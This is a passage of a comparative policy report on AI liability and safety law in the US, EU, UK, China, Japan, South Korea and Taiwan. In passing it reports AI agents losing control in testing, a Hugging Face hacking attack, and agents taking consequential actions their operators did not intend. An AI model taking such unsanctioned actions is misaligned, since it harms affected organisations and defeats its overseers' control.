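Britain's strict liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, implemented the European directive of 1985 and likewise covers physical products. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, has called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In October 2026 it proposed extending strict liability to software and AI systems, with a rebuttable presumption of defect. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the consultation ends on 14 January 2027 and the final report, which Parliament would not have to act on, is likely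 in late 2027.

For now, an English hospital or employer can be liable without negligence, while the foreign developer usually escapes liability. The earlier table of predictions listed this outcome as one that would refute the industrial explanation for an adopter. The proposed reform would match the forecast, but it would also bring Britain back into line with the European law that the Act came from.

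Northern Ireland is a better case for separating the effect of treaty obligations from that of industrial position. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland must implement the new European directive by the same December deadline as the member states because of post-Brexit trade arrangements. A patient in Belfast will have a stronger claim than one in Liverpool because of this treaty obligation. Industrial position cannot explain the difference, since both cities have the same national government and the same AI suppliers.

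### China and South Korea

Around the end of 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a user's lawsuit over wrong information a chatbot had given about a college. After giving the answer, the chatbot had promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court treated generative AI as a service and not a product, so strict liability did not apply and the user had to prove fault and actual harm.

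The judges also warned that strict liability could hinder innovation in China's AI industry, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. This is the most explicit industrial reasoning in any of the seven jurisdictions' liability rules. But the result also follows from older law, because Chinese tort law requires fault unless a statute provides otherwise, and the regulator had already classified chatbots as services in its rules.

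Chinese developers still lose some cases. A court held Baidu liable and ordered an apology after its AI falsely stated that a lawyer had gone to prison, according to OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports a similar appeal ruling, which did not impose strict liability. Users can also be liable. A Beijing court ordered a defendant to apologize publicly for a defamatory video, rejecting the excuse that AI had made it.

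South Korea's AI Basic Act has no rule on compensation, so victims rely on ordinary tort law and the Product Liability Act of 2000. The Product Liability Act covers manufactured goods, and most lawyers read it as excluding software on its own. On that reading, chatbots fall outside the Act, as they do in Japan, because both countries' statutes copied the focus on physical goods in Europe's 1985 directive. Since a 2017 amendment, judges must presume a defect if the victim shows that the injury happened during normal use, that its cause was within the manufacturer's control, and that such injuries do not usually happen without a defect. The amendment made claims easier against South Korea's own carmakers and electronics companies, a change that a government protecting home industry would be unlikely to make.

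### Taiwan has promised rules but not written them

Taiwan's Basic Act requires the government to define who is responsible for harm from high-risk AI, and on what conditions, and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. The government has two years from January 2026 to fix gaps in existing law, according to Tseng's *AI Basic Act*. An insurance scheme would suit a country of small companies because it spreads the cost of a large accident, but the Act does not specify who would pay the premiums.

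The government's 2024 draft excluded research and development from these responsibilities until someone put the technology to use. Two older laws also exempt approved experiments in financial technology and self-driving vehicles from certain licensing requirements and legal liabilities, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Research exemptions help a country that hopes to build a software industry, but universities everywhere want them.

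Until the new rules are in place, victims rely on existing law, which is fairly generous to them. Under Taiwan's Consumer Protection Act, a manufacturer must pay unless it proves that its product met the safety standards of the time. The forecast based on Taiwan's industrial strategy, that hardware suppliers would not share liability, is correct but is very weak evidence that industrial strategy predicts safety provisions.

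### American courts, Congress and the California suit

In the United States, state law decides most injury claims, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. A few months later, the Hangzhou court decided that generative AI was not a product. Both countries develop AI, so industrial position cannot explain why their judges disagreed.

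Members of Congress have proposed both narrowing and expanding AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would have protected developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers published technical details. In the medical example, the doctor and hospital would have had to pay, as the industrial explanation predicts for a developer country. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced three months later, would have classified AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue their developers. Neither bill passed in 2025.

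Meanwhile, states have sued under existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026 on ten counts, including product liability and negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. By November at least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

California sued OpenAI, which is based in the state, on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on a general ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old legal concept for conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents in testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state wants court orders to change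 OpenAI's practices, the profits from those practices, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants.

That penalty is very small if the court counts the attack as one violation and very large if it counts each misled customer as a separate violation. If both defendants are liable, 200,000 violations would cost $1 billion.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit would not directly compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. But California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and a private victim suing for negligence would also have to prove foreseeability. A finding in the state's favour could therefore help private victims who sue.

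This suit is better evidence about public pressure than about California's industrial strategy. A government that put its home companies first would not have brought it, but the state's attorney general is elected and has powers separate from those of the governor and legislature.

### Industrial position or ordinary tort law

The table compares the earlier forecasts with the law in early December 2026.

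| Jurisdiction | Forecast from industrial position | Who pays when a model causes harm | Forecast right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developer: proof of carelessness, or a shield | Unsettled; no federal shield, and some product claims can proceed | Unclear |
| China | Developer: proof of carelessness, or a shield | Developer, if the victim proves fault | Yes |
| South Korea | Developer: proof of carelessness, or a shield | Mostly whoever was careless; strict liability for physical goods | Yes |
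| Taiwan | Chip maker: no liability for hardware suppliers | Mostly the manufacturer or careless user; special rules due by 2028 | Yes, but trivially |
| European Union | Adopter: easy claims against developers, protection for local users | Software makers without proof of fault, for new products | Mostly |
| Japan | Adopter: easy claims against developers, protection for local users | Mostly the user, if careless | No |
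| United Kingdom | Adopter: easy claims against developers, protection for local users | Often the local organisation, sometimes without fault | No, unless reform passes |

Industrial position correctly predicts the liability rules in four of the seven jurisdictions at best, or five if American courts end up requiring proof of carelessness. Assuming in 2022 that every country would keep applying its existing tort law would have given the right answer for six. The exception is the European Union, and even there lawmakers extended a 1985 directive. General tort law is therefore the better predictor, and it also explains details that industrial position does not, such as why Japan treats robots and chatbots differently.

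Assuming no change in these rules is an easy forecast over four years, but it will become less accurate as governments act on their reform plans. Existing law also gives judges room to decide whether AI is a product, and the Hangzhou ruling suggests that concerns about industry can influence their decision.

The "who pays" column is less certain than it looks because courts have decided few cases. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases about harm caused by AI have reached the English courts. In the United States, few people have sued over defamation by AI, and most of those cases have settled or are still pending, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. One man who sought $25 million from Microsoft had to take the dispute to private arbitration.

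A developer is more likely to settle a case it expects to lose, so published judgments may make developers look safer than they are. China's published rulings have a different problem, since they come from a few city courts that do not bind courts elsewhere, and officials choose which rulings to promote as typical.

Taiwan must write liability rules for high-risk AI almost from scratch by January 2028, which makes it a fairer test than any case so far. Rules that make foreign model developers pay and spare local businesses would support the industrial explanation. Simply extending the Consumer Protection Act would support the legal-tradition explanation, unless the extension also made foreign developers pay and spared local businesses.

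## Rules that changed, and rules that differ within one jurisdiction

The seven jurisdictions differ in size, wealth and law as well as in industry, so comparing them at one date leaves many possible causes for the differences in their AI rules. Following one government over time removes most of these differences. The United States had the same constitution and the same leading chip designers in 2023 and 2026, so neither can explain why its AI policy changed in between.

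Suppose the strictness of a government's AI rules, R, depends on industrial position P, legal tradition T and politics X. Politics here covers the party in power, incidents, public opinion and pressure from abroad. Then

R = αP + βT + γX

and the change over a period is

ΔR = αΔP + βΔT + γΔX

Legal tradition hardly changes in three years, so ΔT is close to zero. If industrial position does not change either, only politics can explain a change in the rules. The industrial explanation gains support when a home industry appears and the same government then softens its rules.

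Comparisons within one country work similarly. American states share a national industry and federal law, but most leading model developers are headquartered in California. If a state's position in the industry affects its rules, California's should be more lenient than other states'.

A new government can change industrial strategy quickly, even if the companies stay the same. The illustrative model represents this as a change in λ, the extra weight the government gives to home industry. If λ rises from 1 to 3, the developer country's preferred strictness falls by more than half, from 0.77 to 0.34, while the adopter's falls by a quarter, from 1.67 to 1.25. The numbers are invented, but the logic holds more generally, so a change of party should matter most where home companies pay for the rules.

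### Washington changed course with the president

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This was the main binding federal duty on frontier developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The change in party control easily explains the reversal. Industrial position cannot have caused it, because the same American companies led the world in chips and models before and after.

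The companies' requests changed too. In 2023 OpenAI called for the government to license powerful models, according to CSIS. By 2025 it was asking for relief from state rules. OpenAI was a leading developer at both times. It may have come to fear Chinese competitors more, or it may have asked each administration for what it was likely to grant.

After ending federal rules, the Trump administration tried to stop the states from writing their own. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies withhold AI funding from states with burdensome AI laws, and that the Federal Communications Commission look for state rules that interfered with its work. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state laws.

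These documents do not show whether officials were more concerned about industry or about China. The Action Plan presented winning the AI race as both a national security and an economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The administration has not always sided with the country's leading companies. The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, pointed out in June that the White House, despite its commitment to deregulation, had taken a regulatory approach to Anthropic.

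Policy moved back a little in 2026, with the same president in office. The June order on voluntary testing followed alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. On 29 September, after the Hugging Face attack in July and a similar admission from Anthropic, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

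Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House announced that the six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

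Incidents and public opinion are the most likely reasons for the timing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from shortly before the signing, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and about 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The midterm elections were five weeks away, and local opposition to data centres was already a problem for Republicans.

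Industry influence may help explain why the commitments were voluntary. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. These gifts cannot have caused the January 2025 revocation, though they may have made officials more willing to listen to the companies later. The administration had opposed AI regulation from its first week, so it probably needed little persuading.

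These swings in federal policy were small. Biden had also relied on voluntary commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023, and the order's reporting duty did not require anyone to make a model safer. Federal demands on developers have therefore been voluntary or light since 2023, as the industrial explanation predicts for a country that leads in AI development. Party control and incidents moved policy within that narrow range. Legal tradition could also explain the narrow range, since Congress has never passed a general privacy law either.

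### California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

California's legislature tried to go much further than the federal government. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

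Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September after heavy opposition from industry. His stated objection was that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. But he also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation but later removed it. Under the final law, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

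New York followed the same path. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but negotiations aligned the bill's threshold with California's before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections had already been removed after fierce opposition. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

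Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that month that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| State | Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
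| New York | RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Makers and users of automated tools that influence important decisions about people | Notices, record-keeping and rights for consumers | January 2027 |

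The first three laws reach very few companies. CSIS used Epoch AI's estimates to count three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, a range in which the EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for models but the state laws do not apply. The fines are also small. A violation in California costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest developer that the law's main duties cover. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined 600 times as much in the European Union.

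The industrial explanation does not easily explain why California acted first. The state had the most to lose from regulating developers, yet it passed a binding law while the federal government, which is responsible for the same industry, had none. Party control explains this better, since Democrats held the governorship and the legislature in California, New York and Illinois, while Republicans held the White House and Congress.

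The content of the laws fits the industrial explanation better. According to CSIS, states' most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Illinois, where no frontier developer has its headquarters, requires audits, and California does not. But New York, which has no such headquarters either, dropped its audit requirement, so companies probably influenced legislators there without being important local employers. Two such states are also too few to establish a pattern.

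Ideas and people also moved between these governments. CSIS attributes the similarity of the laws more to the same companies, academics and campaign groups taking part in each debate than to the Brussels effect. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who supported SB 1047, later helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. State legislators had copied the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order, so it remained in use after the order ended.

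Colorado moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 law, the first broad AI law in any state, required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis had "reservations" when signing it, and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect.

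Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but still requires transparency and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1.

Democrats controlled Colorado in both 2024 and 2026, so party control cannot explain the retreat. Federal pressure is a more likely explanation. xAI had sued to block the 2024 law, and on 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later, according to LawFuel, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The legislature then sped up work on a replacement for the law.

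However, Colorado legislators had wanted to change the law before the Justice Department intervened. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the replacement to a bipartisan committee and to wider worries about overregulation, which were also evident in the EU's agreement to delay parts of its AI Act. Most of the 2024 law's costs would have fallen on employers, hospitals, landlords and banks in Colorado. A state that mainly buys AI has an industrial reason to relieve its own businesses of such costs, so the case supports both the industrial and the political explanation. It counts against legal tradition as an explanation, because the rest of Colorado's law had not changed much.

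### Britain's postponed law

Britain has had governments of both main parties since ChatGPT appeared, and neither has passed a frontier AI law. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and left regulation to existing bodies. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models and won the election of July 2024. It put the idea in its first legislative programme but then repeatedly postponed the bill.

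The British government changed course in February 2025. It declined to sign the declaration of that month's AI summit in Paris, and in the same week it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept testing models for dangerous capabilities but stopped working on bias. The Guardian reported later that month that ministers had delayed the AI bill to align with the new Trump administration.

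Other governments and summits changed their vocabulary at about the same time. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit in India. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the Indian summit that Vice President Vance had sought in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). A developer country, two adopters and India made similar changes, so industrial position is an unlikely cause, and American pressure or imitation is a better explanation.

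Events in 2026 gave the British government reasons to return to its promise. In September Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament of several cases that summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended, including an incident at the AI Security Institute (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The institute's tests had also shown rapid progress in hacking, with the length of tasks that frontier models could reliably finish doubling every five months since late 2024.

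In November a committee of MPs identified ten gaps in British AI safety rules. Developers have no legal duty to report incidents, for example, and the government has no power to stop a dangerous release. The committee also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party.

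The government refused anyway, citing the risk of losing access to frontier models. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, added on 6 December that no country could pass such a law alone. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

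Reynolds and Byrne belong to the same party in the same country, but they disagree about whether companies would leave. Ministers may be more cautious than backbench MPs because they would have to answer for a shortage.

Britain has passed no such law under Conservative or Labour governments, which supports the withdrawal form of the industrial explanation and also fits the British tradition of leaving technology to existing regulators. Neither explains why Labour made the promise and then retreated. Britain already depended on American developers for the most powerful models when Labour wrote its 2024 manifesto. The political explanation best accounts for the retreat, because the government in Washington had changed since then. Incidents led American companies to sign a voluntary accord but have not yet produced a British law.

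### Europe postponed duties on its own businesses

The European Union softened its AI Act in July 2026 by delaying the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls the safety of a lift. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI inside products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due to start.

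The official reason is that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, which made compliance hard to prove, and that several member states had not yet set up the authorities to check it. The European Commission first proposed linking the starting dates to the availability of the standards, with the two dates above as the latest possible ones. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament chose fixed dates.

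Competitiveness was the other reason. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, links the proposal to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy, which warned that excessive regulation could hold back European companies. The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from no longer requiring companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. That requirement was unrelated to the late standards, so the delay cannot fully explain the proposal.

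The savings are tiny for an economy of about €18 trillion. The delay to the high-risk duties accounts for at most €204 million, around a thousandth of one per cent of GDP. If competitiveness was a serious motive, legislators must have had in mind larger effects that the Commission did not estimate, such as companies deciding not to build or use AI. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

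Both sides lobbied heavily. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, argued in February that compliance was not realistically possible without standards (DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026)). CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that the law now contains. Consumer groups, trade unions and digital-rights campaigners opposed the changes. The Commission had wanted to abolish the duty to register systems that companies judge not to be high-risk, but these opponents won back a simplified form of it.

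The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. The Council and Parliament both added that ban after the Grok scandal the following winter. The same law therefore weakened duties whose cost worried businesses and added a prohibition after an incident had angered the public.

The Union's industrial position did not change between 2024, when it adopted the AI Act, and 2026. Party control is not a strong explanation for the changes either. The 2024 elections moved the Parliament to the right, but the responsible committees backed the changes by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, so support came from well beyond one side. Economic policy had changed more than either, as the Draghi report made competitiveness a common goal of governments and the Commission.

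The choice of which rules to soften fits the industrial explanation best. High-risk duties fall on the many European companies that build specialised software or put AI into machines. Legislators also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and into its own product-safety law, which suits an industry where Germany and Italy are world leaders. They kept the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies. An adopter that wanted to protect local businesses without sparing foreign developers would make the same choices.

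This also has an innocent explanation. The duties on models had applied since August 2025 and already had a Code of Practice to explain them, so legislators had no missing standards to wait for. But late standards do not explain the change for machinery or staff training. The case favours industrial strategy over both rival explanations, though it supports position only in that Europe's position determined who would benefit.

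### France and Germany resisted model rules in 2023

A domestic AI industry appeared during the negotiations over the original AI Act. In December 2022 the Council adopted a common position that would have extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose AI. France and Germany supported it. Three researchers founded the AI developer Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and by June it had raised €105 million. Aleph Alpha, a German developer founded in 2019, announced more than $500 million in funding on 6 November 2023, with Bosch and SAP among its backers.

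In late October 2023, negotiators on the EU AI Act seemed close to agreeing on tiered duties for the largest models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Mistral had been lobbying for the same approach. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders.

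Emmanuel Macron was president of France and Olaf Scholz chancellor of Germany at both dates, so a change of party cannot explain the shift. An AI incident does not explain it either, since one would more likely have pushed governments towards stricter rules. The timing is therefore among the best evidence for the industrial explanation.

Three facts weaken it. The duties under discussion had become much more demanding since 2022, because the Parliament proposed its own rules for foundation models in June 2023, so France may have objected to the new content. According to CSIS, member states' negotiators had been reluctant from the start to put duties on frontier developers. And Italy joined the objection without a company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. A general wish for a European AI industry would explain all three countries' behaviour, but not why many other member states accepted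 the duties.

On 8 December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding duties despite opposition from France, Germany and Italy, including stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The three countries did win concessions, and open models were exempted from some documentation. They have almost half of the Union's population, but blocking a law in the Council takes at least four member states, and the Parliament also had to agree. A company that can sway its national government may therefore have much less influence over European law. A forecaster who treats the Union as a single adopter will predict the outcome correctly but miss the dispute, and one who looks only at France will get the law wrong.

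Aleph Alpha moved away from competing in large general models in 2024, and Mistral signed the whole Code of Practice in 2025. If industrial position drove Germany's view, its government should have become more willing to regulate models after 2024. Germany did sign the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, while France, which still has Mistral, did not. This fits the industrial explanation, although Germany also changed government in 2025.

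### China softened its chatbot rules in three months

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the closest match between the rise of a new industry and the softening of a rule. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023. On 11 April, Alibaba presented its own model, Tongyi Qianwen, and the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules the same day. The softer final version came out on 13 July.

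The draft covered the development of models as well as services for the public. If a chatbot produced forbidden content, the company would have had three months to retrain the model so that it did not do so again. Serious violations would have carried fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000.

The final rules excluded models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. Companies no longer had to guarantee that their training data was accurate, only to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. The final rules kept the content controls and security assessments but dropped the three-month deadline and the specific fine. New articles encouraged companies to develop their own chips and software and to share computing power.

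The internet regulator published the draft alone but issued the final version with six other bodies, including the ministries for science and for industry and the main economic planning agency. These bodies are responsible for growth, and they joined when the articles promoting it were added. In late April the Politburo had called for attention to developing general AI, encouraging innovation and preventing risks.

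The Communist Party governed throughout, and no public incident prompted officials to tighten or loosen the rules. Chinese companies and legal scholars criticised the draft during the consultation, so lobbying may have contributed to the changes, though outsiders saw little of it. The content controls that survived came from older internet rules, so legal tradition explains them. Industrial strategy accounts well for the provisions that officials removed.

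Abiri argues that rivalry with the United States could account for the same changes. Washington had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and ChatGPT's success had embarrassed Chinese companies. A government that feared falling behind would also have freed research from the rules and encouraged domestic chips. Industrial protection would have burdened foreign providers, while rivalry would have excluded them altogether, but American chatbots were already unavailable in mainland China, so the final text does not show which motive drove the changes.

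Regulators in many countries soften drafts after hearing from companies, so a single revision is modest evidence that industrial strategy shaped the rules. Later Chinese rules provide a partial check. Chinese models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, and over that time the government kept adding content duties but added no binding duties on catastrophic risk, which would have slowed the companies that train the largest models.

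## Evidence from larger samples

Outsiders saw little of what Chinese companies told their regulator in 2023. But the European Commission publishes the responses to many of its consultations, so researchers can compare what organisations in strong and weak AI economies asked for before the AI Act existed.

### What 505 organisations wanted in 2020

From February to June 2020 the Commission invited comments on a White Paper that set out options for what became the AI Act, and it received 1,216 responses. Political scientists analysed 505 of them, excluding those from private citizens, organisations outside the Union and unidentified senders. Companies and business associations sent about 40 per cent of the 505.

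Respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. They used a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged the concern ratings into one score and the requirement ratings into a score for preferred strictness, then used a regression to predict each group's scores.

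| Type of organisation | Concern about AI (1–5) | Preferred strictness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Every group wanted fairly strict rules, but businesses wanted less strict ones than the other groups did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The researchers measured the sector's strength with 17 indicators, including AI companies per head and start-up funding. A business's predicted strictness score was about 4.4 in a country with the weakest sector and about 4.1 in one with the strongest.

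This is the best statistical evidence for the first step of the industrial explanation, that companies with more at stake ask for lighter rules. The effect is small, since 0.3 points is less than a tenth of the scale's range.

The explanation also implies that companies that build AI resist rules more than companies that buy it. Technology firms scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.4). Only about 50 of the businesses were technology firms, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. But the result fits the June 2023 open letter in which Siemens, Airbus and other buyers of AI opposed the draft Act.

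The study measures what organisations want, which can differ from what governments enact. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, warned in the consultation that strict liability for AI would have "a chilling effect on innovation", but four years later the Union extended strict liability to software. The same AI Act also applies in all 27 member states, so nobody can check whether countries where businesses wanted lighter rules got them.

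The consultation closed more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and its questions were about AI systems in general, not the largest models. Respondents could also rate a requirement "very important" without committing to anything. A company that supported record-keeping in 2020 may have changed its mind after estimating the cost.

### What governments write in their AI strategies

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, scored the text of the latest national AI strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then used a clustering method to group strategies with similar scores, without deciding in advance which countries belonged together.

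| Cluster | Members among the seven jurisdictions | Some other members |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, United Kingdom; in the EU, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Sweden | Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Colombia |
| Balanced, with ethics and regulation | South Korea; in the EU, France and Germany | Canada, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced, with the economy and public services | China, Japan; in the EU, Estonia, Greece and Lithuania | Argentina, India, Singapore |
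| Little emphasis on any theme | In the EU, Cyprus and Finland | Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

The clusters do not match countries' industrial positions. The United States, China and South Korea, the three model developers, are in three different clusters, and each shares its cluster with countries that mainly buy AI. The clusters also do not match Bradford's American, Chinese and European regulatory models, since EU members appear in all four clusters.

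A government's strategy doesn't reliably predict its law on AI safety. The clusters appear to match safety duties better than position does, because South Korea, France and Germany share a cluster and all three have binding duties on frontier developers. However, Canada is in the same cluster and has no such duty, and the EU duties that apply in France and Germany also apply in Italy and Sweden, whose strategies resemble the American one.

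The result also depends on which document represents a country. Antoine and Chalmers used the AI Action Plan of July 2025 for the United States, and they note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would give the country a different position. One of their two main measures contrasts language about ethics and regulation with language about growth and innovation. This treats safety and industry as opposites, which is part of what the industrial explanation has to prove.

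Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and found 95 with a national AI strategy. They coded 74 strategies available in English for particular commitments, recording 1 if a commitment appeared and 0 if it did not.

Almost all the strategies support AI research (71 of 74) and endorse the ethical use of AI (68). Most aim to build national capacity (61) or to become a leader in AI (59). Only 23 include human rights among their goals, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation.

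These counts weaken any explanation that relies on ambition, such as the earlier one that Taiwan's rules are light because its government hopes to build a software industry. If about 80 per cent of strategies aim at leadership in AI, that aim cannot explain much of the difference between strict and lenient governments. Actual spending might explain more of it, but Faveri and Bhasin did not record budgets.

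Only 15 strategies name national security as a goal, so rivalry between states is not a prominent theme either. However, Faveri and Bhasin caution that governments often put security policy in separate documents.

The study offers some evidence of copying. National strategies in Africa closely resemble the African Union's continental strategy, which lacks only two of the national goals. However, governments may have followed the African Union, or the African Union may have summarised what its members already wanted.

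The coding gives one sentence on human rights the same value as a whole chapter. Some countries appear more than once because Faveri and Bhasin counted updated strategies separately. About two thirds of the strategies date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence of how governments responded to ChatGPT.

*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) examines the strategies of 25 countries at different income levels and finds that most governments follow a "pro-innovation" approach in which the state helps companies grow. Only a minority say they want to lead in setting technical standards, and most defer to international ones. Many governments therefore seem to want an AI industry but not to write the rules for it.

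### What larger collections of rules contain

Strategies mostly state aims, so testing the industrial explanation requires data on the rules themselves. Digital Policy Alert, the database behind the monthly *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, monitors more than 60 jurisdictions daily, according to Buza and Taha's October 2026 edition. It recorded over 600 AI policy developments between 2021 and April 2024.

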